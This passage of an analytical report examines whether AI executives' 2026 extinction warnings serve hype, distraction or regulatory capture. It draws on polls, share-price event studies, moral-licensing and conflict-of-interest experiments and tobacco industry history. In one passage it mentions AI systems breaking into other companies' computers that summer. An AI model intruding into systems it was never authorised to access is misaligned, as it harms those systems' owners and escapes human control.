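This only partly supports the first step. Readers rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, so a higher rating could mean that they thought AI was more powerful or just that disaster was more likely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. A reader could also believe that AI can destroy things without believing that it can do a company's accounts.

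Warnings of extinction have done poorly in tests of political messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children were the most effective. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a similar difficulty at the research firm Engagious. In its first round of tests, the firm told people to worry about catastrophic risks because others had warned of them, which did not make a plausible case. The same people supported all six of the policies the firm proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

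None of these researchers asked anyone to buy a product or invest in a company. A direct test would show investors three versions of the same description of an AI company: one plain, one claiming that its AI will be immensely powerful, and one warning that its AI could kill everyone. If investors offered more money after the warning than after the plain description, the warning would have helped the company attract investment. If they also offered more than after the claim about power, the danger itself would have added to the company's appeal. The researchers would need to repeat the test with business customers, who have to deal with the product's faults.

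### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think the warnings also benefit the companies by drawing attention away from harm that AI already does. Alexander, who rejects this theory, describes it as the idea that coverage of extinction takes newspaper space away from plagiarism and water use. A 2023 editorial in Nature, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Bristow and colleagues describe a broader version of the argument, in which talk of extinction diverts regulators, academics and funders as well as readers.

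The distraction theory and the hype theory do not depend on each other. A warning could draw attention away from copyright or biased hiring software, or persuade people to buy shares, without doing both.

Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments to test whether warnings about existential risks distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read headlines about existential risks rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points out of 5. The increase in the third experiment was smaller and could have been due to chance. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where the same headlines lowered ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of 10. After adjustment, that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, these ratings were 0.11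 points higher among people who had read the headlines, probably by chance. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

The experiments are good evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals from other concerns, at least over a few minutes. The warnings could still crowd out other issues in news coverage and foundation funding, where space and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says that Hoes and Gilardi leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could test those effects by tracking grants, news coverage and legislative hearings before and after a prominent warning. Bristow and colleagues report that people who reject the distraction argument sometimes dispute that extinction research takes more than its share.

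Altman's 2023 Senate testimony does not fit well with the claim that AI leaders warn of extinction to distract from present harms. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as concerns, but not the threat to humanity's existence. Two weeks later, though, he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which mentioned none of the concerns he had listed.

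### Share prices

Investment in AI has grown enormously since the warnings of 2023, but that does not show that the warnings attracted it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI and also worry about where it was heading.

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of one announcement from everything else that moves a share price. The researcher first looks at perhaps 200 earlier trading days to estimate how the share usually moves with the market:

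expected return = *α* + *β* × market return

Here *α* is the share's expected return on a day when the market does not move, and *β* is how strongly the share's return responds to market moves. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return.

Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September 2026, and American markets next opened on Monday the 14th. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that Nvidia closed 3.4% lower that day and the S&P 500 index 0.5% lower. Suppose that *α* is zero and *β* is 1.8 (both invented). Nvidia's expected return would be 1.8 × −0.5%, or −0.9%, and its abnormal return would be −2.5%. If the standard deviation of Nvidia's daily abnormal returns is about 1.5 percentage points (also invented), the abnormal fall would be about 1.7 standard deviations. Researchers normally look for about two, so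 even a fall this large could be chance. Subtracting the market's movement may also hide part of the effect, because the same news may have pulled the whole market down.

Price movements across companies are more informative than one company's share price. AI-linked shares had already fallen sharply in Asia, according to Rappler's *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026). *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on Monday morning in New York an index of chipmakers was down almost 6%, while Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%. Landymore (2026) described such rises as "a little boost", despite the headline *Fear of AI Destroying Humanity Cause Certain Stocks to Skyrocket*.

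The shares that rose are weak evidence for the hype explanation, because investors who had concluded that AI was about to become far more powerful and profitable should have bought chipmakers too. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg a different reason for the rises. If progress slows, he said, the largest technology companies can stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already have, while Nvidia loses orders. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic would give companies such as Meta time to catch up. Both explanations concern the proposed slowdown, so they could hold even if the danger had not impressed investors.

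Amodei had combined a warning with a call to slow down, so the price changes cannot show how investors would respond to a warning alone. Other news was moving the market that day. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt had reached 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week.

Applying the method to the companies that warn most is harder still. Anthropic and OpenAI were private in September, so they had no daily share price. Investors value private companies in funding rounds that may be months apart, and new models and higher sales also change the price between rounds. The companies also often issue warnings alongside product news, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

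Market turbulence also makes investors' reactions harder to detect. If the standard deviation of Nvidia's daily abnormal returns doubled to 3 percentage points, a 2.5% fall would be less than one standard deviation and very hard to distinguish from an ordinary daily loss.

Research on AI and share prices has examined related questions, but not how investors respond to the warnings. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) is an event study of AI model releases, not warnings. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to measure daily news about different kinds of AI risk. Shen then compared shares that usually rise when there is more news than expected about one kind of risk with shares that usually fall.

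Only news in the misinformation category made a reliable difference to returns. The shares that rose with it earned about 0.5 percentage points a month more than the others, after adjusting for other known influences. But the news on that category's busiest days was mostly about government policy, including the EU's AI Act and the companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen concludes that these shares do well when AI policy becomes clearer and badly when it becomes less clear, and that investors want higher returns for taking that risk. If so, investors pay attention to what AI news implies about regulation, which is the *k* in the formula. The study does not show how they respond to talk of extinction, because the category for AI safety failures did not yield a measure that Shen could test.

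### Public opinion

Pollsters repeatedly asked the public about AI in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. That wording makes it easy to express concern, and only 38% were very concerned. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. Quinnipiac found that more people feared what humans would do with AI (52%) than what AI agents would do by themselves (33%).

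Most of the public also wants rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought so in an October AP-NORC poll.

Support for a complete halt depends on what other options a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In a September Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause. People who chose a slowdown in the Quinnipiac poll might well have agreed with that statement too.

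Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 26% of respondents to the Politico poll thought the leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt, while about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. The rest did not necessarily think the leaders were sincere, since some may have had no opinion or suspected a different motive. Quinnipiac found that 74% of its respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A large part of the public therefore seems to believe the warnings, or at least share the fear, while distrusting the people who give them.

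These polls cannot show that the leaders caused the fear. AI systems had broken into other companies' computers that summer, which might have alarmed people even without warnings from Amodei or Altman. A longer comparison suggests that politics also matters, since liberals and conservatives had three years of the same warnings but responded differently. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. Later in September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

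Quinnipiac found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from its result in March 2026, before most of that year's gravest warnings.

The fear, distrust and demands for regulation found in the polls would be a disaster for an advertising campaign, but would suit a company pursuing regulatory capture much better. The polls are therefore evidence against the hype explanation, but they don't make regulatory capture any less likely.

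### Whether the plot would be foolish

Alexander calls the supposed corporate plots "incredibly dumb". The polls partly support him, since voters who are persuaded that a company's product may kill them are likely to want it restrained. If Greg Brockman had given the November warning as a sales pitch, he would have been undermining the campaign for lighter regulation that he had already helped to fund.

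The usual reply is that investors may take the warnings as evidence that the technology is powerful, while voters conclude that it is dangerous. A private company needs money from a fairly small number of investors, and it needs the money soon, while laws take years. A company that expects to run out of cash before Congress acts might accept the risk of regulation.

Investors read the same news as voters and think about what governments will do. The two audiences also overlap when a company sells shares to the public, because some of the buyers are voters. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a CNBC headline suggesting that OpenAI ruled out a public share sale in 2026 at about the time Altman backed the slowdown. That makes it harder to explain his September statement as preparation for an imminent sale, though OpenAI still had private investors to impress.

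Another weakness of the argument that the plot would be foolish is that a plan can be bad for an industry and still good for one company in it. Suppose a warning adds $3 billion to the value of the company that gives it but provokes regulation that costs the industry $10 billion, a quarter of which falls on that company. The company gains $500 million and its competitors lose $7.5 billion. This would explain why a frontier developer might warn while Nvidia prefers reassurance. But the explanation requires that warnings impress investors, and there is little evidence that they do.

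Whether a warning is profitable doesn't settle whether it is sincere, because a sincere warning may also make money and an insincere executive may misjudge the audience. The response still matters, because it affects how many publicists would choose to warn. In the invented example from the first section, 90% of believers and 75% of publicists would give a public warning, so hearing one hardly helped to tell them apart. If warnings clearly cost a company money, perhaps only 20% of publicists would give one. The likelihood ratio would rise from 1.2 to 4.5, and a listener who began with even odds would then put the chance that the speaker is a believer at about 82%.

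That calculation depends on what executives expected when they spoke. Altman could not have known in 2015 or 2023 how investors and voters would react in 2026, so the September share prices and polls have little relevance to why he first gave a warning. They are more relevant to why he and Amodei were still giving warnings in November, when both could have read that three-quarters of Americans did not trust them.

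## Psychology experiments: licence, disclosure and the replacement excuse

Warning of catastrophe could make it easier for an executive to keep building, even if the warning does nothing for the company's share price. Psychologists and economists have tested related ideas, mostly on students and online volunteers. They have asked whether people behave worse after doing something good, whether advisers become less honest after disclosing a conflict of interest, and whether people do more harm when they expect others to do it anyway.

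### Credits and credentials

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reports the best-known experiments on moral licensing. In the first, some Princeton students judged five sexist statements about "most" women, such as that most women are not really smart. Others judged the same statements about "some" women, which are harder to reject, and a third group judged none. All then imagined running a cement company and said whether a job negotiating with building contractors suited a man or a woman better. On a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral and higher numbers favoured a man, men who had judged the "most" statements averaged 5.1, while men in the other two groups averaged 4.4 and 4.6. Women's answers hardly differed between the groups.

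In the second experiment, 132 students chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. The best applicant was a white man in one version, and a white woman or a black man in the others. Students who had been able to pick the woman or the black man were then more willing to say that a different job suited a man or a white person (4.8 against 4.4). Picking the best applicant required no sacrifice from the students and was very weak evidence of their attitudes. Signing the 2023 extinction statement also required very little sacrifice.

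Psychologists explain such results in two ways. One is that a good deed earns moral credits, which can offset a later bad deed. The person still sees the bad deed as bad but feels that the good one makes up for it. The other explanation, which Monin and Miller preferred, is that a good deed provides moral credentials, which make the next act look innocent. A man who has just rejected sexist remarks can favour a man for a job and see this as a judgement about the job.

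An AI executive could use either moral credits or moral credentials to justify launching a model. With credits, the executive would think, "I've warned everyone, so I'm entitled to launch this model." With credentials, they would think, "I take the danger seriously, so if I'm launching this model, it must be reasonably safe." Someone who thought the danger was imaginary would have no unease to relieve and would need no licence to build, so evidence of licensing would also be evidence that the fear was real.

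### How well licensing has held up

Researchers usually measure licensing with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If *d* is 0, a random person who has done a good deed is as likely as not to behave worse than a random person who hasn't. If *d* is 0.31, the chance is about 59%, and if it is 0.87, about 73%. (Some of the figures below use Hedges' *g*, which is nearly the same.)

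| Evidence | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Monin and Miller's original result | 0.87 |
| Many Labs replication of it, 2016 | 0.15 |
| Average of 91 studies, 2015 | 0.31 |
| Larger set of studies, corrected for publication bias, 2019 | −0.05 or 0.18 |
| Online replication of the hiring experiment, 2024: ethnicity | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Online replication of the hiring experiment, 2024: gender | −0.50 to −0.38 |
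| Newest meta-analysis, corrected: people whom others observed | 0.51 |
| Newest meta-analysis, corrected: people whom nobody observed | About 0 |

The average of 0.31 comes from *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken and colleagues, 2015), which combined results from 7,397 people and found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. That is a sign of publication bias, in which journals print striking results and researchers leave dull ones unpublished, so the published average is too high. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for this in two ways. One method left no effect and the other left an effect of 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspected that the first figure was too low and the second too high.

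Attempts to repeat the experiments have mostly failed. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports tests with 105, 150 and 940 people, none of which confirmed an earlier finding that people donate less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated Monin and Miller's hiring experiment online with 932 people and found almost no effect for ethnicity. For gender, people who had been able to choose a woman first were less inclined to favour a man afterwards.

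Chambers (2024), in *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, called this a "resounding non-replication". Štěpán Bahník, a reviewer, suggested that social change might explain the different result. Students in 2001 may have felt that they were choosing the black or female applicant despite the applicant's race or sex, which would feel virtuous. It might not feel virtuous now if people think they are choosing the applicant because of race or sex, as they may.

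But a change in attitudes to race and sex can't explain failures in other areas. In *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), 22 doctoral students repeated randomly chosen experiments on subjects from tax to green shopping, usually with two and a half times as many participants as the originals. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications. Another 20% of the replications showed the opposite, moral consistency, in which one good act leads to another, and 72% showed neither.

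All of those replications took place online, which may matter. Rotella, Jung and colleagues, in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted them by whether anyone could see what participants did. Where participants answered directly to an experimenter or knew that others would see their responses, the effect was 0.65 before correction for publication bias and 0.51 after. Where nobody was watching, it was 0.13 before correction and disappeared afterwards. They attribute the difference to reputation, since someone who has already impressed an audience can behave a little worse without losing its good opinion.

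The result for observed participants comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, and after correction the plausible values range from 0 to 0.79. The original experiments were also not designed to test observation, so some other feature of the observed studies could explain the result. Monin and Miller's third experiment provides contrary evidence. A second experimenter, who did not know which applicant the student had picked, handed out the later question. Students with credentials favoured a white officer about as much with this experimenter (4.8) as with the original one (4.9), while students without credentials did so less (4.2). But only 30 students took part, across three groups.

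On present evidence, people do not show licensing reliably. The effect is probably absent or very small when they act unobserved, and may be moderate when others are watching.

AI leaders warn in public, so the result more favourable to licensing applies to them. But Rotella and colleagues expect only small lapses, and say that people won't steal a car after giving to charity. Building a machine that one thinks might kill everyone is not a small lapse, so licensing more plausibly explains a skipped test or a softened promise than the decision to build. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies like Anthropic spend on average 10% of their computing power on safety, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. An effect of 0.51 standard deviations would cut the average to about 8%, and one of 0.18 to about 9.3%.

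A warning could also make a leader more careful. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) found reliable licensing only in experiments where the second act was actively bad, such as cheating (effect size 0.25). It found a larger effect in the opposite direction (0.44) in experiments where people agreed to a small good deed and were then asked for a bigger one. This resembles the position of an executive who has signed a statement about extinction and is then asked by employees or legislators for something more expensive.

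Donnelly and colleagues list several proposed conditions for licensing but consider them poorly understood. One proposal is that a good deed may lead to licensing if it required no sacrifice, and to consistency if it did. According to *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review by Mullen and Monin, people tend towards consistency when they connect their good deeds with their values, and towards licensing when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. If both ideas are right, the leader most at risk of licensing is one who signs a statement that requires no sacrifice and thinks of it as a task completed.

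### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Most licensing experiments have little in common with a public warning about AI, because the good deed in them is unrelated to the bad one. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) is closer, because it tested whether people treat others worse after warning them to be on their guard.

Cain, whose doctoral dissertation has the same title, describes the design. The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, were either advisers or estimators. Advisers, who knew that a jar of coins held between $10 and $30, examined it closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. They earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator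 guessed high. In half of the conditions that rewarded advisers for high guesses, a note in bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser earned money.

The average jar held $18.16. The advisers' suggestions were as follows:

| What the adviser gained from | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion | Average excess over the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
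| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosing the conflict made the advice worse. The average suggestion rose from $2 above the true value to $6 above it, so an estimator who subtracted $4 because of the disclosure would have been no better off than one who saw no disclosure. Cain and colleagues found that people generally do not discount such advice as much as they should.

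Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects the estimator to discount the advice raises the figure to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers who might have felt guilty about misleading a trusting stranger feel less guilty once, in Cain's words, "the audience has been warned". The 2005 experiment could not separate the two. The same team examined both in further studies, published in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

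Other researchers have found that disclosure can improve advice. Cain and Banker (2020) review three such results in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found less bias when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found less bias when people could punish bad advisers, and Sah found less when advisers followed a professional norm of putting clients first.

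Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In Koch and Schmidt's version, for example, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so feedback often exposed a figure outside that range as a deliberate lie. A doctor who recommends a drug too often can nearly always say that it seemed right at the time. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the point is reasonable. Both sets of results could be correct if disclosure restrains people who can be caught but emboldens those who can plausibly deny doing wrong.

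Such denial is easy for an AI executive, because nobody can yet prove that a particular release made a catastrophe more likely. Like Cain's advisers, the executive also has money at stake and warns the people who may be harmed. After giving the warning, the executive may be tempted to think that governments and the public have the information they need and that the rest is up to them.

The experiment differs from the AI case in several ways. The experimenters wrote the disclosure, whereas AI executives choose to give their warnings. The disclosure was about the adviser's motives, while Amodei and Altman warn about the technology. An estimator could protect themselves by ignoring the advice, but a member of the public can't opt out of a catastrophe. Advisers could exaggerate to make up for distrust, which has no obvious equivalent in AI because training a bigger model doesn't make up for distrust.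 Only the licensing part of the effect would apply to AI, and the 2005 figures do not show how large that part was.

### When someone else would do it anyway

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), the economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested the replacement excuse with live mice. Each participant could take about 10 euros and let a mouse die, or refuse the money and save it. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died. In one condition, each person decided alone about one mouse. In another, eight people decided at the same time about eight mice, all of which died if even one person took the money.

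Significantly more people agreed to the killing in the group. The researchers also asked participants how likely their own choice was to make the difference, and those beliefs explained much of the result. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, which used charity donations instead of mice, and the effect grew when participants made the decision again.

People in the group might take the money because refusing would probably not save any mice. If each of the other seven has a 50% chance of taking it, someone who refuses gives up the money for a 1 in 128 chance of saving the mice. Even if people in groups behaved no worse than people deciding alone, the rule would make the outcome much worse. At the same 50% rate, eight people deciding alone would kill four mice on average, while a group of eight would kill all eight mice 255 times out of 256.

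The experiment shows that believing "someone else will do it" changes what people do when real lives are at stake, but not that the belief is merely an excuse. Participants who thought they had almost no influence were usually right, and someone who cared only about how many mice died could take the money in good conscience.

In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), the economists Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested when the replacement excuse leads people to act selfishly. Participants in their experiments could take an action that paid them at others' expense. In some versions, another participant could take the action if the first one declined. Where people broadly agreed that the action was immoral, having a possible replacement made no clear difference to participants' choices. Where no such norm existed, participants were more likely to take the action if someone else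 could do so in their place.

The two studies differ in their stakes and in how participants made the choice. Falk and colleagues' participants shared a single outcome with seven others, while Bartling and Özdemir's participants each decided whether to act themselves or leave it to a replacement. This difference may explain why deciding in a group still made killing more common, even though many people would call it immoral to kill a mouse for money. People may find it easier to blame a group than one successor.

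If Bartling and Özdemir are right, how well the replacement excuse works in AI depends on what researchers and executives think of one another's work. Most people in the industry do not regard training a frontier model as shameful, so the excuse should work well there. It could weaken if enough colleagues came to agree with Coxon's accusation that the companies were "gambling with our lives".

The excuse is also less accurate for an AI company than for a mouse experiment. The eighth person to take the money kills no additional mice, but another AI company can speed up the whole field, so the entry calculation includes a term for added speed. A leader who sincerely reasons that "someone else would" should want to know how large that term is and should welcome a rule that stopped other companies, while one using the argument as an excuse would prefer not to look into either.

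### Companies that do good and then harm

In *License to Ill* (2013), the organisational researchers Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong looked for licensing in the records of 49 large American companies from the Fortune 500. Firms with a stronger record of social responsibility later tended to act more irresponsibly towards groups such as employees and customers. The link was stronger where the chief executive made a public display of being moral.

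That last result is weak evidence of licensing, though it resembles the case critics make against the AI industry. The sample was only 49 firms, and Ormiston and Wong could not assign good deeds to them at random. A company that is expanding fast may fund more good causes and also have more accidents. Journalists may look harder for misconduct at a company whose chief executive talks about ethics. A company is also made up of many people, and those who run its charity programme may never meet those who mistreat its suppliers.

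Even when a good deed comes before a harmful one, the first may not have caused the second. In *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility* (2012), the economists Matthew Kotchen and Jon Moon studied nearly 3,000 companies over 15 years and found that those that did more harm also did more good, apparently to make up for it. A company that expects trouble might do the good first. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (2012), Merritt, Effron and colleagues found that participants who expected to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a black job candidate, first tried to show that they were not racist.

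In that case the warning would be preparation for the conduct, which would follow even if the warning had no effect on the person's conscience. Altman's 2015 blog post, published shortly before he proposed an AI laboratory, could be an example.

People may also license themselves with good deeds they have only promised. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Moral Licensing or How Charity Can Help Ruin the World* (2018) describes a study in which people who expected to give blood or help at a fundraiser were more likely to prefer a white job candidate to a black one. If that result holds up, a company's pledge to do safety research could make it less careful before it had done any. The evidence is weak, though, because this is a single study and many licensing results have failed to replicate.

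### Motivated reasoning

A rival explanation, which requires neither guilt nor a good deed to relieve it, is motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion that suits one's interests while feeling that one has judged the matter fairly. Cain and Banker give the example of a doctor with a financial interest in treatment B. They argue that the doctor more often sincerely asks what is best for the patient and concludes that it "could also be … B". People imagine instead that the doctor thinks treatment A is best for the patient but chooses B for the money.

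The coin-jar experiment contains a faint sign of this. Advisers also privately estimated how much each jar held, and earned money if they were accurate. Those who profited from high guesses gave higher private estimates than the other advisers, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

Motivated reasoning and licensing predict different states of mind in an AI executive. A licensed executive suspects that a launch is wrong but feels entitled to it anyway, whereas a motivated reasoner thinks the launch is right. The most convenient belief for someone selling AI would be that it is safe, and Huang and Zuckerberg said something close to that for years. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going very badly is not convenient in the same way. If self-interest has distorted his reasoning, it more likely affected his judgements that Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals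 and that its presence speeds up the field only a little. Whether building is justified depends on those judgements, as does his company's value, and outsiders find them hard to check.

### How to test a chief executive

No experiment has tested whether warning the public makes the head of an AI company, or any other company, less careful. This is hard to test because licensing is a claim about what the same person would have done without the warning, which nobody can observe.

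Researchers could run a closer test with ordinary managers, randomly assigning each to record a public message about either a danger in their product or something neutral. Every manager would then decide whether to delay a launch for an extra safety test, with real money depending on the choice. If fewer managers delayed after the warning than after the neutral message, say 40% against 50%, that would be evidence of licensing, while a higher rate after the warning would be evidence of consistency. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would require nearly 400 managers in each group. The same method could never work on the chief executives of frontier developers, because there are only a handful of these companies.

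Comparing a leader's conduct before and after a warning is a poor way to measure the warning's effect, because the events that prompt warnings also change conduct. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the month after Amodei's long essay on the dangers, as licensing predicts. But after his September call for a slowdown, the company let in outside evaluators and delayed pretraining a model, as consistency predicts. Competition could explain the first change, and the summer's break-ins could explain the second.

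Private messages would reveal more than the timing. A sincere leader who skipped a precaution because of the race would probably discuss how close rivals were and how far a delay would set the company back. A leader acting on a licence would be more likely to mention the company's good record, for example by arguing that it had already been open about the risk and so could go ahead without another test. Evaluators with an employee's access to internal discussions might see such remarks. They would still need to check whether the company skipped more precautions after its warnings, since people can mention their good deeds without being influenced by them.

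## Tobacco: denial, warning labels and support for regulation

Outsiders can read few of the AI companies' internal documents, but lawsuits have made public those of older industries whose products were also dangerous. For each industry, we can ask what the firms knew, what they told the public, what they did, and what they asked of government.

For decades, cigarette makers mostly hid what they knew about the dangers of smoking, evidently because they expected the truth to reduce sales. Their example does not support the idea that companies like to advertise how dangerous their products are. It does not refute the hype explanation either, because a more dangerous AI may also be more useful, while a deadlier cigarette is no better to smoke. The years of denial are therefore a poor guide to why an AI executive would warn of catastrophe. Closer parallels are the times when cigarette makers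 accepted warning labels, asked for regulation and paid for advertisements against smoking.

### Denial

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Medical journals had linked smoking to lung cancer, and newspapers had just reported that tobacco tar caused tumours in mice. The executives hired John Hill, who ran a large public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that supporting science would be better than shunning it, because they could use research to create doubt.

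On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers*, an advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. It described the link between smoking and cancer as a theory and said the companies believed their products were not harmful. In the text that PBS reproduces, the companies also pledged to pay for research under "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity and national repute", with advice from scientists who had no interest in the industry.

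Internal papers later showed what some people in the industry knew. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research and wrote that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The companies had defended themselves in court by arguing that smokers chose freely. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a memo from the industry's lobbying group explaining that they could not use this defense if smokers were addicted.

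An executive who signed the Frank Statement in 1954 might honestly have thought it was still an open question whether smoking caused cancer, but that excuse grew weaker every year. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that Philip Morris and other companies had broken racketeering law. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009, finding that the companies had made false statements and "knew of their falsity at the time", and that the statements were not "sincere attempts to persuade".

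The cigarette makers were calmer in public than in private, and Coxon describes a similar but smaller gap among AI executives. The Frank Statement is a reason not to give a company much credit for promising to fund safety research, unless the researchers, like outside evaluators, can publish what they find.

### The warning on the packet

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission then moved to require health warnings on packets and in advertisements. In 1965 Congress passed a weaker law, which the industry came to accept. From 1966, the law required the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" on every packet, but not in advertisements.

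Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, call the tobacco companies the law's long-run winners. They are not neutral, since Eubanks had led the government's racketeering case. In exchange for printing a one-sentence label, the companies got pre-emption, which barred federal agencies, states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising on health grounds. This spared them the dozens of different local rules they might otherwise have faced.

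The label also helped the companies in court. When smokers sued, claiming they had not been told of the danger, the companies could point to the warning on every packet and argue that anyone who read it and kept smoking had accepted the risk. The companies also argued that smokers could not use state courts to demand stronger warnings than Congress had chosen. In 1992 the Supreme Court partly agreed, holding that a 1969 revision of the law blocked claims that later advertisements should have carried more warnings, but that smokers could still sue for fraud.

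A company can therefore benefit from a true warning about its own product, as Anthropic may from the risk factors in its prospectus. But an AI executive who warns of extinction gets much less legal protection than a cigarette maker got from its label. A company can argue that customers accepted a risk when they chose to use its product. It can't easily argue this about people killed by a pathogen that a terrorist designed with AI, because they may never have used AI.

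The withdrawal of cigarette advertisements from American television and radio, which Congress ordered in 1970, looked like a bigger sacrifice. At the time, broadcasters who ran cigarette advertisements also had to carry free messages against smoking. Those messages affected people more than the advertisements did, according to Glantz and colleagues, and the industry wanted them gone. Once the advertisements stopped, broadcasters no longer had to carry the messages, and the companies spent their money on other kinds of marketing. An outsider who counted only the lost advertising would have wrongly concluded that the companies had acted against their own interests.

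*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, which shows that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements were ineffective. The companies promoted these agreements to head off binding rules and gain access to governments. The AI companies' voluntary accord of September 2026 could serve the same purpose. Unlike the cigarette makers, though, Amodei proposed a binding law two months later.

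### Philip Morris and the 2009 law

In the 1990s Philip Morris and its rivals sued to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no authority to do so. Philip Morris then began asking Congress to give the FDA that authority. The company had been considering this change before the ruling. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* quotes an internal presentation from 1999 that called it "desirable to work with regulators" on products meant to be less harmful.

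Congress passed the law in June 2009. It let the FDA set standards for tobacco products, reduce their nicotine and restrict their marketing. Philip Morris's two largest rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it, and opponents nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's main brand. In August, Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller firms, but not Philip Morris, sued to overturn the marketing rules.

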